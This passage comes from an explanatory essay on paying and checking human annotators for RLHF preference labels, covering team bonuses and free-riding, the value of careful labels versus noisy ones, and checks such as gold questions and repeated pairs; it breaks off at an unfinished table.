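Repeat business also matters for finding the right price. The simulated cars needed about 800 rounds of trial and error, even after practising. A requester that changed its rates once a week would need more than 15 years for that many rounds. It would do better to offer different rates to different groups of annotators at the same time and compare the results.

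### When annotators share a bonus

Annotators can truly free-ride if the requester pays them as a group according to how well the reward model performs. Each then gains from the others' care, as the vehicles in the fleet do.

Suppose that an annotator who takes care over a share η of their pairs adds $1,000 × η to the value of the reward model, at a cost to themselves of $625 × η² in effort. The first-best level of care, which the requester would ask for if it could see effort, is 0.8. At that level each annotator adds $800 of value at a cost of $400. Now let N annotators divide the whole value equally. Each bears the full cost of their own care but receives only 1/N of the value it adds, so each chooses η = 0.8/N:

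| Annotators sharing the bonus | Care each one chooses | Value added by each | Each annotator's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | $800 | $400 |
| 2 | 0.4 | $400 | $300 |
| 5 | 0.16 | $160 | $144 |
| 10 | 0.08 | $80 | $76 |
| 100 | 0.008 | $8 | About $8 |

In a group of ten annotators, each would gain $400 instead of $76 if everybody worked at 0.8. But if nine of them did, the tenth would still gain by slacking, because an annotator receives only 10 cents of every dollar their own care adds.

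Dividing the money differently would not solve the problem. Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that if a team can see only its joint output, and its members' pay must always add up to exactly that output, no sharing rule leads them all to choose the first-best effort. This holds even if the rule gives unequal shares or includes sudden jumps and fines.

*Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes (Border, 2004), fills in the details of the proof. Suppose three annotators are all working at the first-best level, where a small reduction in effort saves about as much as it reduces the value of output. One of them slacks a little, which saves $10 of effort and lowers the value of the model by $10. To deter this, the payment rule must take at least $10 from whoever slacked. Nobody knows who that was, so it must take $10 from each of them, or $30 in total. But pay has to add up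 to output, which has fallen by only $10, so the three can lose only $10 between them.

A team can avoid free-riding by letting some of the money go to someone outside it. Border gives an example of such a rule. With ten annotators, it could pay each a $500 bonus if the reward model reaches $8,000 of value, which is what ten people working at 0.8 would produce, and pay them nothing if it falls even slightly short. An annotator who expects the others to do their part gains $100 by doing the same, because the effort costs $400, and gains nothing by slacking. The bonuses total $5,000, and the outsider gets the remaining $3,000.

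Holmstrom sees running schemes of this kind as an important role for the principal, the party that hires the team. He suggests that it gives firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members. A requester already fits this role because it owns the reward model, pays bonuses from its own budget and need not give annotators the full value of their work.

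The requester also has a reason to want the annotators to fail. In the example, the requester keeps $3,000 if the model is worth $8,000, but $7,999 if the model is worth a dollar less. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) raises this problem for any outsider who collects the money that a team forfeits. The problem is especially awkward here because the requester would normally run the evaluation that decides whether the model reached the target, so annotators would have good reason to want an independent evaluator.

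Rasmusen also shows that Holmstrom's impossibility result depends on people being indifferent to risk. If they dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, a team can keep all the money and still achieve first-best effort by threatening its members with a lottery. If output falls short, what he calls a "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who receives the entire output. If any rule that keeps the money in the team can achieve first-best effort, this one can. Annotators seem unlikely to accept such a contract, and people with little money to forfeit may not have enough at stake for the threat to work.

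A more basic weakness of the all-or-nothing bonus is that it needs a precise link between effort and results. Liu and colleagues describe a finished model's performance as a delayed and noisy sign of any one annotator's effort. Developers judge the model on dozens of measures, after mixing the person's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data. If luck affects whether the model reaches the target, $400 of effort is worthwhile for a $500 bonus only when it raises the chance of getting the bonus by at least 80 percentage points. One annotator among thousands would raise it by far less. Even without luck, an annotator who expects everyone else to slack has no reason to work, because one person cannot reach the target alone.

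A shared bonus is more likely to work in a smaller group. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only a team's joint output. Their analysis of US employment data was consistent with this. A requester could try a shared bonus with, say, five pharmacists who label all the questions about drug interactions, and test the model on those questions alone.

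Individual checks would give most annotators a stronger incentive, but other people's results can help the requester interpret those checks. If nearly everyone does badly on the same batch, the pairs were probably difficult, and it would be unfair to treat each annotator as careless. Holmstrom found that paying people according to how they compare with one another is useful only because it provides this kind of information, and that competition has no value in itself. On that view, a leaderboard is useful if it helps the requester tell careless work from difficult work.

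## What careful labels are worth to the requester

A requester can't set a sensible price for careful labels without knowing how much it gains from them. Some of the answer follows from simple statistics, and the rest comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately reversed some labels and measured how much worse the trained model became.

### How much a careless label reveals

Suppose 60% of careful annotators would choose the short answer about ibuprofen. An annotator who takes care over a share η of their pairs, and flips a coin for the rest, chooses it with probability:

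1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Here p is the probability that a careful annotator would choose the short answer, not a price as in the vehicle game. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) uses the same formula for chatbot users who are asked which of two replies they prefer. With full care, the short answer gets 60% of the labels. With half the care (η = 0.5), it gets 55%, so its lead over the other answer falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

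In 100 labels, chance typically moves the count for the short answer by about 5 in either direction, whether the labels are careful or half-careful. With careful labels, the count averages 10 above an even split, twice the typical variation, but with half-careful labels it averages only 5 above. To make the smaller lead stand out as clearly, the requester must halve the variation in the percentage, which takes four times as many labels because the variation shrinks with the square root of their number.

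For close calls, the standard error of an estimate of p from n labels is about 1/(2η√n). Each label therefore carries η² as much information as a careful one, and the number needed grows with 1/η²:

| Care, η | Share of labels reversed | Labels equal to 100 careful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 156 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 400 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 625 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 10,000 |

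The middle column is the noise rate, the measure most experiments use. It equals (1 − η)/2, because half of the random labels are correct by chance. A noise rate of 50% means that every label is random.

Theoretical work on training language models points to the same rule. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a limit, proportional to 1/(η√n), on how far a model trained on noisy pairs can fall short of the best one. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) finds that when preferences are hard to tell apart, the number of labels needed for reliable training grows at least as fast as 1/η². Both results depend on simplified descriptions of a language model.

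Carelessness wastes a larger share of the information on clearer pairs. If 95% of careful annotators would choose answer A, it takes about 396 labels at η = 0.8 to estimate that percentage as precisely as 100 careful labels. But a requester rarely needs such precision. If it only wants to know which answer people prefer, a majority of five labels at η = 0.8 will be right about 98% of the time.

### More care or more labels

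For close calls, the best level of care η for the requester is therefore the one with the lowest full cost per label divided by η². Raising care from 0.5 to 0.8 is worthwhile if it multiplies the cost of a label by less than 2.56, which is (0.8/0.5)². Raising it from 0.8 to 1 is worthwhile only if it multiplies the cost by less than about 1.56.

For an illustration, take the annotator from the previous section, whose cost of care is $5 × η² per label. If the requester could observe care and pay in proportion to it, it would have to pay $10 × η² per label. Suppose each label also costs $2 in overheads, such as generating the two answers and handling the data. The requester wants as much information as 10,000 careful labels would provide:

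| Care, η | Pay per label | Full cost per label | Labels needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $4.50 | 40,000 | $180,000 |
| 0.8 | $6.40 | $8.40 | 15,625 | $131,250 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $12.00 | 10,000 | $120,000 |

The annotators' total pay is $100,000 in every row, because pay and information per label are both proportional to η². The totals differ only in overheads, which the requester pays on four times as many labels at η = 0.5 as at full care, so in this example it should buy full care.

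That conclusion depends on how much annotators charge for the last bit of attention. If they wanted $12 for full care instead of $10, the total would be $140,000, and the requester should settle for 0.8. Care also costs more when the requester can't see effort and has to pay for checks. The rule also leaves out an advantage of buying more labels, which is that 40,000 can cover more prompts than 10,000.

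### Errors that annotators share

The η² rule assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Random errors mostly weaken the signal. If 73% of careful annotators prefer answer A, the reward model should score it 1 point above answer B. At η = 0.5, only 61.5% of the labels favour A, and the gap shrinks to 0.47. The reward model still ranks A first if there are enough labels.

A developer can partly undo this shrinkage by weakening the penalty that reinforcement learning usually includes for moving too far from the original chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that multiplying all the scores by some factor has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that factor. If careless labels roughly halve the scores, the developer can compensate by halving the penalty.

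But someone in a hurry may not flip a coin. It is easier to pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. If an annotator who skims picks the short answer with probability s, the short answer's share of the labels becomes:

ηp + (1 − η)s

Setting s to 1/2 gives the basic model. Now let s be 0, so that everyone who skims picks the long answer, and let 60% of careful annotators prefer the short one as before. At η = 0.8, the short answer gets 48% of the labels, so the reward model scores the long one slightly higher. At η = 0.5, the short answer gets only 30%. Buying more labels only makes the wrong ranking more statistically certain. The ranking is correct only if annotators take care over more than 83% of their pairs.

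*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters who work under the same conditions and whose judgments drift in the same direction. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random error, but a reward model is likely to learn a consistent error, and a larger dataset does not reliably prevent that.

An annotator's overall accuracy can be misleading. A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) estimated a drug's effect on adverse events separately from each of three annotators' labels. One annotator made random errors, which pulled the estimate towards zero, to 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but one missed events mainly among treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly among untreated patients, which gave 1.43. By the same logic, a requester might do better with an annotator who is wrong at random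 on 10% of pairs than with one who is wrong on 5% but always in favour of the longer response.

Human labels can match a task's own scores less often than coin flips would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's preferences about a simulated robot hand with the scores the task assigns. The two disagreed on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another. Random carelessness would push disagreement towards 50% but not past it, so these rates suggest that people shared a mistake or judged something the scores leave out.

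If a reward model scores long answers too highly, a developer can subtract points for length, but a model trained with that penalty may become more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way. Its average answer shrank from 204 tokens (word fragments) to 170, its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The likely reason is that the penalty discourages hedging, which adds length, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

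When annotators share a shortcut, careful labels are worth more to the requester than the η² rule suggests. The requester can offset random labels by buying more labels, but it can offset a shared shortcut only by getting annotators to stop using it, or by correcting the reward model and accepting the risks.

### What noise does to the trained model

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the effect of noise on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. The researchers treated a large reward model as the source of correct labels. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers, which the researchers labelled with noise rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained the smaller model on those labels and measured its win rate, meaning how often its new answers scored higher than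 those it wrote before training.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, when care (η) is only 0.1, but did harm at 50%. Raising care from 0 to 0.2 therefore improved the win rate far more than raising it from 0.8 to 1.

This is consistent with the buying rule, which gives the cheapest way to obtain a given amount of information. Gao and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed, and their results suggest that extra information becomes less valuable once the model has plenty. A requester with a very large dataset may reasonably decide that labels at η = 0.8 are good enough, but one that can afford only a few hundred labels from lawyers has more reason to pay for full care.

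Gao and colleagues also found that purely random reversals, errors concentrated on close calls, and errors caused by imprecise scoring had similar effects. None of these consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the result doesn't show that errors shared by many labelers would be equally harmless. The trained model had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

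Im and Li later showed that how much noise a model tolerates depends on the preferences it is learning. They trained Llama models to prefer statements showing a particular behaviour, and raised the noise rate from 0 to 50%. When a model's internal representations of the two sides were far apart, accuracy fell only at high noise rates. When they were closer together, as with statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, accuracy began to fall at lower rates. An instruction-tuned model tolerated noise best and a smaller model worst. Careful labelling is therefore likely to be worth most on subtle comparisons, which also take annotators longest.

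*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a neighbouring field, training on problems with an answer key rather than on preference labels. The models' accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the key rose, and the harm was already measurable at 20% to 30%. At 50% noise, none of the modified training methods tested improved accuracy by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all finished 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data.

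### Correcting labels after buying them

The requester would have less reason to pay for careful labeling if a developer could cheaply correct for noisy labels. One approach is to change the training method. For each label, Chowdhury and colleagues take the usual training loss and subtract part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. If 20% of labels are reversed, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite one a weight of −0.33. On average, the result equals the loss from clean labels. In their tests, models trained this way were more robust to noise than models trained the standard way.

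The correction removes the shrinkage but doesn't restore the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues' limit, with its factor of 1/η, already includes the correction, so a requester still needs four times as many labels if they are half-careful. The method also requires the noise rate. The researchers tune it by trial and error, but a requester that checks its annotators could estimate it from those checks.

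Filtering removes suspicious labels before or during training. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs where one answer was clearly better. This worked when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even after discarding more than half the data. It did not help with random reversals, because those are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The filter also relied on the reward model that supplied the correct labels, which a real requester wouldn't have.

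*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data on four public datasets. The most consistent method had six existing reward models vote on each pair and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with the label. On one dataset of conversations, this raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.00 to 7.29. Removing suspicious labels generally worked better than reversing them, because many of these labels came from vague prompts for which neither answer was good. When the researchers could choose what share of the data to remove, 20% to 30% usually worked best.

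These gains show that a smaller, cleaner dataset can be better than a larger one. But a requester that discards 25% of its labels pays a third more for each one it keeps. Yeh and Li also had no labels known to be correct to compare against, so they could not measure how many good labels each method discarded. They scored the trained models with a separate reward model, which might share some of the voters' biases.

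A more recent method leaves out labels that conflict with the reward model's scores for similar prompts and answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three datasets in which some labels had been deliberately reversed. The method cut the reward model's squared error by 11% to 36% compared with ordinary training. The finished chatbot improved less on some tests, such as one safety benchmark where its score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

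Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if errors follow a consistent pattern. In the length example, 70% of the labels favour the long answer at η = 0.5, so a filter based on majority agreement could remove the careful labels and keep the careless ones.

Filters can also flag honest disagreement as noise. When Pan and colleagues ran error-detection software on public datasets, it flagged 1.4% of the labels in one and 48% in another. If all the flagged labels in the second dataset were random errors, η would be less than 0.05. It seems more likely that many were reasonable choices the software could not predict.

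Filtering people works better against random errors than filtering labels, because a coin flip can't be detected from a single label but does affect an annotator's record. Suppose one annotator has η = 0.9, another has η = 0.1, and each supplies 500 labels. Pooled, the 1,000 labels have an average η of 0.5 and are worth 250 careful ones. The first annotator's 500 labels alone are worth 405, so the requester gains by discarding the second annotator's labels. Cai and Li used this idea to keep only the labels of users who appeared attentive, and found that it improved the trained model. A requester that can identify inattentive annotators could also stop buying from them.

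### Why pay cannot follow the finished model

These experiments measure the average effect of noise across a whole dataset. A single annotator's effect is far too small to detect, so the requester can't use the same method to pay each annotator for what they added.

Suppose 1,000 annotators supply equal numbers of labels, all with η = 0.8, and one of them starts flipping a coin for every pair. The noise rate across the dataset rises from 10% to 10.04%. Based on Gao and colleagues' results, the trained model's win rate would fall by less than 0.04 percentage points. To distinguish a drop that small from chance, the requester would need roughly ten million test comparisons for each of two models, one trained with the annotator's labels and one without. Checking every annotator this way would require repeating the test for the other 999.

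Training results also vary by chance from one run to the next, so Gao and colleagues ran each experiment five to ten times. A difference of 0.04 points would be too small to distinguish from that variation. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is nearly impossible to assess an annotator reliably from the finished model alone.

Errors that many annotators share are easier to see in the finished model than one person's errors, but no easier to trace to an individual. If hundreds of annotators favour long answers, the chatbot may become noticeably wordy, yet removing any one person's labels would leave it just as wordy. The requester can use the average value of careful labelling to decide how much to spend on it, but has to examine the labels to decide whom to pay.

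## Measuring an annotator's care when no answer is known to be right

To check a label, the requester has to compare it with something: an expert's label for the same pair, an answer agreed in advance, the annotator's own label from another day, or the expected choice when a better model wrote one of the answers. All four comparisons test care, but they differ greatly in how much they reveal and in how easily an annotator can pass without reading.

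### Why disagreement does not prove carelessness

Suppose 73% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Two of them, picked at random, will both choose A 53% of the time and both choose B 7% of the time, so they agree about 61% of the time. Someone who flips a coin agrees with either of them 50% of the time. Careful annotators can't do better than 61% on comparisons like this one, so a rate that low doesn't necessarily mean sloppy work.

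In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students with an hour of training compare 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair, and each could choose either answer or neither. They made the same choice on 59% of pairs, while random choices in the same overall proportions would have matched on about 36%. They chose opposite answers on 19% of pairs.

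At another time, the same students rated each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The preferences implied by these ratings matched their direct choices on only 60% of pairs, about as often as the students agreed with each other. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, but on 12% of pairs a student rated one answer higher and chose the other.

About 13% of pairs produced sharp disagreement in the direct comparison, but these were mostly different from the pairs that produced it in the ratings. Pairs that were hard to judge should have caused disagreement in both formats, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of it. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't measure how carefully the students worked, so some of the disagreement may still be due to carelessness. But they had deliberately left the meaning of "quality" open, and a requester that sees low agreement should check its own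 instructions before it blames the annotators.

A developer can also give more weight to examples on which people strongly agree, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* proposes. That may make training steadier, but it doesn't show whether the people who disagreed were careless.

### The chance of passing one check

Each check ends in a pass or a fail. Let q be the chance that an annotator passes when they have judged the pair with care. If they flip a coin instead, they pass half the time, because a coin is equally likely to match or miss whatever the requester compares it with. An annotator who takes care over a share η of their pairs therefore passes with probability:

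ηq + (1 − η)/2

This is the same as 1/2 + η(q − 1/2). Now define the signal strength, c, as 2q − 1. It is 0 if careful annotators pass no more often than a coin would, and 1 if they always pass. Substituting it gives the formula that Liu and colleagues use:

chance of passing = (1 + cη)/2

If careful annotators (η = 1) pass 70% of checks, c is 0.4, and someone with η = 0.5 passes 60%. The requester can calculate η from an annotator's pass rate using η = (2 × pass rate − 1)/c.

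The difficulty is luck. Over 20 checks, chance typically moves a pass rate by about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is the whole difference between these two annotators. Suppose the requester wants no more than a 5% risk of failing the fully careful annotator, and no more than a 5% risk of passing the half-careful one. If p₁ and p₀ are their chances of passing one check, the number of checks it needs is roughly:

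n = [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The square roots measure how much luck affects each annotator's results, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a 5% risk on one side. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.6, the answer is about 243 checks, with a pass mark of about 65%. A stronger signal reduces the number dramatically:

| Careful annotators who pass, q | Signal strength, c | Pass rate at η = 0.5 | Checks needed to tell η = 1 from η = 0.5 |
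|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 55% | 1,055 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 60% | 243 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 65% | 92 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 70% | 39 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 74.5% | 13 |

The approximation is poor when almost everyone passes. An exact calculation for c = 0.98 gives 17 checks, with one miss allowed. Finer distinctions take many more checks. To tell η = 1 from η = 0.8, the requester needs about 1,470 checks at c = 0.4 and about 47 at c = 0.98.

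### Agreement with an expert

The most familiar check is to have an expert, such as a senior annotator, label some of the same pairs and to count how often the two agree. Let p be the share of careful annotators who prefer answer A, and let pₑ be the chance that the expert prefers it. A careful annotator and the expert agree if both pick A or both pick B, which gives:

c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

If 73% of careful annotators choose A on a pair and 27% choose B, an expert who is certain to choose A gives c = 0.46. If every pair were like this, the requester would need about 177 checks to tell full care from half care. If the expert leans towards A only as much as everyone else does, c falls to 0.21 and the requester would need more than 900 checks. If the expert is certain to choose B, c is −0.46, and careful annotators pass only 27% of the time, while those who flip a coin pass half the time.

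For a whole batch, the requester can use the average c across its pairs. The check works well if most pairs have a clear winner and the expert sees it the same way as the annotators. The expert also has to be careful, because taking care over only half of the pairs cuts c in half, and the requester then needs about four times as many checks.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert check would need on four public datasets. They estimated how opinion divides on each pair, using reward models for two of the datasets and existing quality scores for the other two. They then calculated the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one that used the exact division of opinion on every pair. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, reaching a reasonable error rate took roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator. The fourth dataset, from the company Skywork, needed far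 fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so a weekly review could require an expert to repeat a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible, and point out that a company that could afford it could have the experts do the labelling in the first place. The company would then need a way to check the experts.

Expert labels are expensive for the long, difficult pairs that took annotators 419 seconds each. At $100 an hour, an expert's label for one of these pairs costs $11.64, and 243 such labels cost about $2,800. The requester can also train on the expert's labels, so the money isn't all wasted, but it is a lot to spend on checking whether one person is paying attention.

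### Gold questions

With a gold question, the requester records whether the annotator gives the agreed answer. If 95% of careful annotators would give it, c is 0.9, and about 24 questions are enough to tell full care from half care. The requester can use the same questions for everyone, so an expert has to review them only once.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two conditions for a good gold question. Its answer should be nearly certain, since otherwise an honest annotator may fail it. It should also look like the rest of the work, because annotators who can recognise it can save their effort for it.

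To find such questions in a large dataset, the researchers use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer each answer. The requester keeps the pairs with estimates furthest from 50%. Among the tenth of pairs with the most extreme estimates, the model predicted the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets tested. Two other reward models gave similar results.

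Some of these predictions were easier than ordinary labelling. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and counted the safe answer as the preferred one. For conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, they left out ties. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so agreement with them shows only that the reward model can predict another model's labels.

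#### An experiment with 90 annotators

Liu, Cai and colleagues then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website that researchers use to find paid participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Everyone received a base payment, and those who answered both gold questions correctly earned a bonus of half that amount. In the task description, the researchers told participants about the bonus and warned them that the gold questions would look similar to the others.

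Half of the participants got real gold questions, which the reward model had selected. The other half got the same two pairs with an added line, such as an instruction to select the first response to receive the bonus. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to test attention, but they are easy to spot. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven questions:

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
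|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the real gold questions were more accurate on other questions, so the gold questions helped identify careful annotators. But those who failed were not just clicking at random. If careful people always answered correctly, the failing group's 81.1% accuracy would correspond to η = 0.62, compared with 0.84 for those who passed.

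Two questions are also too few to judge anyone fairly. A person who flips a coin passes both 25% of the time, and one who takes care half the time passes both 56% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can identify the checks more easily when there are only a few.

The comparison between real and instructed questions is weaker evidence. The gaps differ by 4 points, or less than a third of a question per person. Even if all errors were random, that difference would typically vary by about 5 points between experiments of this size. The added instructions also made the task confusing. In one case, the added line told people to select a response full of tips for making an ex feel bad, while the general instructions told them to choose the safer response.

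The researchers suggest that real gold questions may make annotators more careful. Their experiment can't show this, because every participant faced gold questions and could earn the bonus, and those who passed may have been just as careful without them. To find out whether checks raise effort, a requester would have to give some annotators the same work with no checks or bonus, and compare the two groups' accuracy on ordinary pairs.

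#### When a reward model picks the questions

A reward model learns from earlier labels, so an annotator who passes its gold questions has shown that they agree with earlier annotators. Suppose those annotators skimmed and favoured long answers. The reward model might then be most certain about pairs in which one answer is much longer, and the requester would turn those pairs into gold questions. Anyone who always picked the longer answer would pass, while a careful annotator who preferred a short answer would fail. If the requester trained its next reward model only on labels from people who passed, that model would learn the same bias.

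High agreement between the reward model and the recorded labels doesn't rule this out, because the people who supplied the labels may share the bias. The Prolific experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers chose its seven ordinary questions from pairs for which another reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%, so "accuracy" there means agreement with earlier labels on fairly easy pairs.

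The two conditions for a good gold question also conflict. Pairs with a nearly certain answer tend to be easy, but most of the work is not. One question in the experiment was about how to smuggle weapons across a border, and an annotator might see at a glance which answer is safer. An annotator could get every question like this right and still skim harder pairs, such as two long answers about blood-pressure tablets.

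Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts review the reward model's shortlist before the requester uses it. The experts should not see which answer the reward model favours. The requester could also choose the final set so that the longer answer is correct in half of the questions. Someone who always chose the longer answer would then pass half the time, as they would by flipping a coin, so the formula above would also apply to them.

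### Showing the same pair twice

In a self-consistency check, the requester takes a random sample of pairs the annotator has already labelled, mixes them into later work and records whether the two labels for each pair match. The check needs no expert and no agreed answer. An annotator with unusual taste can also pass, since someone who always prefers a short answer about ibuprofen to a long one will choose the short one both times, even if most people prefer the long one.

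Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency as the better check for preference labels. In their main example, c is 0.98, so careful annotators repeat their choice 99% of the time. They ran 10,000 simulated trials for each setting and compared self-consistency's errors with the fewest that any expert check could achieve. Self-consistency made fewer errors over a wide range of sample sizes. Its advantage was largest on datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion on most pairs is almost evenly divided. Seventeen repeats are enough to tell full care from half care, and at $5.82 a label they would cost the requester about $99.

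#### How consistent careful people are

That low price depends on the figure of 0.98, which Liu and colleagues assumed. They did not ask any annotators to label the same pair twice, so the advantage comes from calculation and simulation.

A 73–27 split of opinion can arise in two ways. In the first, 73% of people firmly prefer answer A and 27% firmly prefer answer B, so each person repeats their choice almost every time and c is close to 1. In the second, everyone is unsure but leans towards A, so each person would pick it 73% of the time. A careful annotator then matches their own earlier label only 61% of the time, and c is 0.21. In this second case, repeating a question measures care no better than comparing the annotator's label with that of an expert who leans the same way.

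There is some reason to expect this sort of uncertainty. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of evidence that people answer questions they have no real opinion on and construct preferences on the spot from the context. They add that this is common for value judgements. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often changed their preference when the format changed, but this is weak evidence of how often they would have changed it if the question had stayed the same.

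A requester can measure consistency by paying a small group well, giving them plenty of time, and showing them the same pairs a few weeks apart. If they make the same choice 80% of the time, c is 0.6, and by the same approximation the requester needs about 92 repeats per annotator instead of 13.

Liu and colleagues write c as 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that a careful annotator's two labels disagree. But if careful annotators pass with probability 1 − δ, c should be 1 − 2δ. This makes little difference when δ is 2%, because c is 0.96 instead of 0.98. When δ is 20%, c is 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the requester needs more than twice as many repeats.

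Their model also treats care as a single event that covers both showings of a pair. An annotator might instead read carefully the first time and skim the second. If each showing gets careful attention with probability η, independently of the other, both get it with probability η², and the chance of passing becomes:

(1 + cη²)/2

At c = 0.98, an annotator with η = 0.5 would then pass about 62% of repeats, and a requester that used the original formula would estimate their care at only 0.25. A small improvement by a very careless annotator would also barely raise the pass rate, which matters if pay depends on the result. Raising η from 0 to 0.1 would add half a percentage point, compared with nearly five points under the original formula.

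#### The annotator who always picks the longer answer

The main objection to self-consistency is that an annotator can be perfectly consistent without reading anything. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes 100% of repeats, while a careful annotator who occasionally has second thoughts passes 99%. The requester would then rate the careful annotator slightly lower.

Liu and colleagues don't address this directly. In their model, a label made without care is a coin flip, so a consistent shortcut cannot occur. The closest they come is a remark in an appendix that careless behaviour is easier to detect when it follows a "fixed pattern". That is true if the requester compares the labels with what careful people would choose, or checks how often the annotator picks the longer answer. It isn't true if the requester only counts matching repeats, because an annotator who follows a fixed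 pattern gets a perfect score.

The requester can catch some shortcuts by changing how it presents a repeated question. If it swaps the positions of the two answers, someone who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time. Swapping doesn't catch annotators who always pick the longer answer, but gold questions whose correct answer is the shorter one would. Often picking the longer answer is a reason to look further but doesn't prove carelessness, since some people prefer detail.

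An annotator who sees a pair again after ten minutes may also pass by remembering what they clicked, so the requester should wait longer and place plenty of other work in between. An annotator who hands the work to a chatbot is harder to catch. If the chatbot answers consistently, its answers will match from one day to the next, and it will probably do well on gold questions too.

A framework called *ARTICLE* uses self-consistency in a related way, with language models that learn from examples in their prompts estimating the quality of an annotator's work. It aims to remove unreliable annotators while keeping a diversity of perspectives. In tests on two datasets about offensive speech, its developers found it a robust way to identify reliable annotators. Offensive speech suits this approach because honest people disagree about it, but consistency has the same limit there. A person who labels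 every post that contains a swear word as offensive is consistent, whether or not they read the rest of the post.

### Comparing answers from two unequal models

Cai and Li, who also worked on the gold-question study, designed a check for the labels that chatbot users provide. The company can't insert a gold question because the user writes the prompts, and it can't easily ask the user to judge the same pair again. But it can choose which models write the two answers.

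Suppose model A is better than model B, and careful users prefer its answer 74% of the time. Someone who clicks at random will choose model A's answer 50% of the time. The company records how often each user picks model A and estimates their care from that rate. Choosing model A's answer counts as a pass, so the pass-probability formula applies with c = 2μ − 1, where μ is the share of careful choices that go to model A.

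A requester could use the same method with paid annotators. Every label then also serves as a check, so the requester doesn't have to buy repeats or expert labels beyond the few tens that Cai and Li suggest for estimating μ.

The estimate of a user's care depends heavily on μ. Suppose a user picks model A 60% of the time. If μ is 0.6, the user is fully careful. If μ is 1, the user is careful only 20% of the time. The company can't distinguish these cases from the labels alone and needs outside evidence about the models. Cai and Li mostly assume that μ is known and is the same for everyone. But model A may be much better at programming and no better at poetry, in which case a careful user who asks only about poetry will look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

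The company also has to choose how unequal the models should be. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, and had a reward model make the careful choices. They trained a language model on all the labels, and then again on only those from the 80% of users who appeared most attentive. The table gives its win rate against the version before training, along with the number of labels needed to tell full care from half care by the formula above:

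| Models that wrote the answers | μ | c | Labels needed per user | Win rate, all users | Win rate, attentive users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
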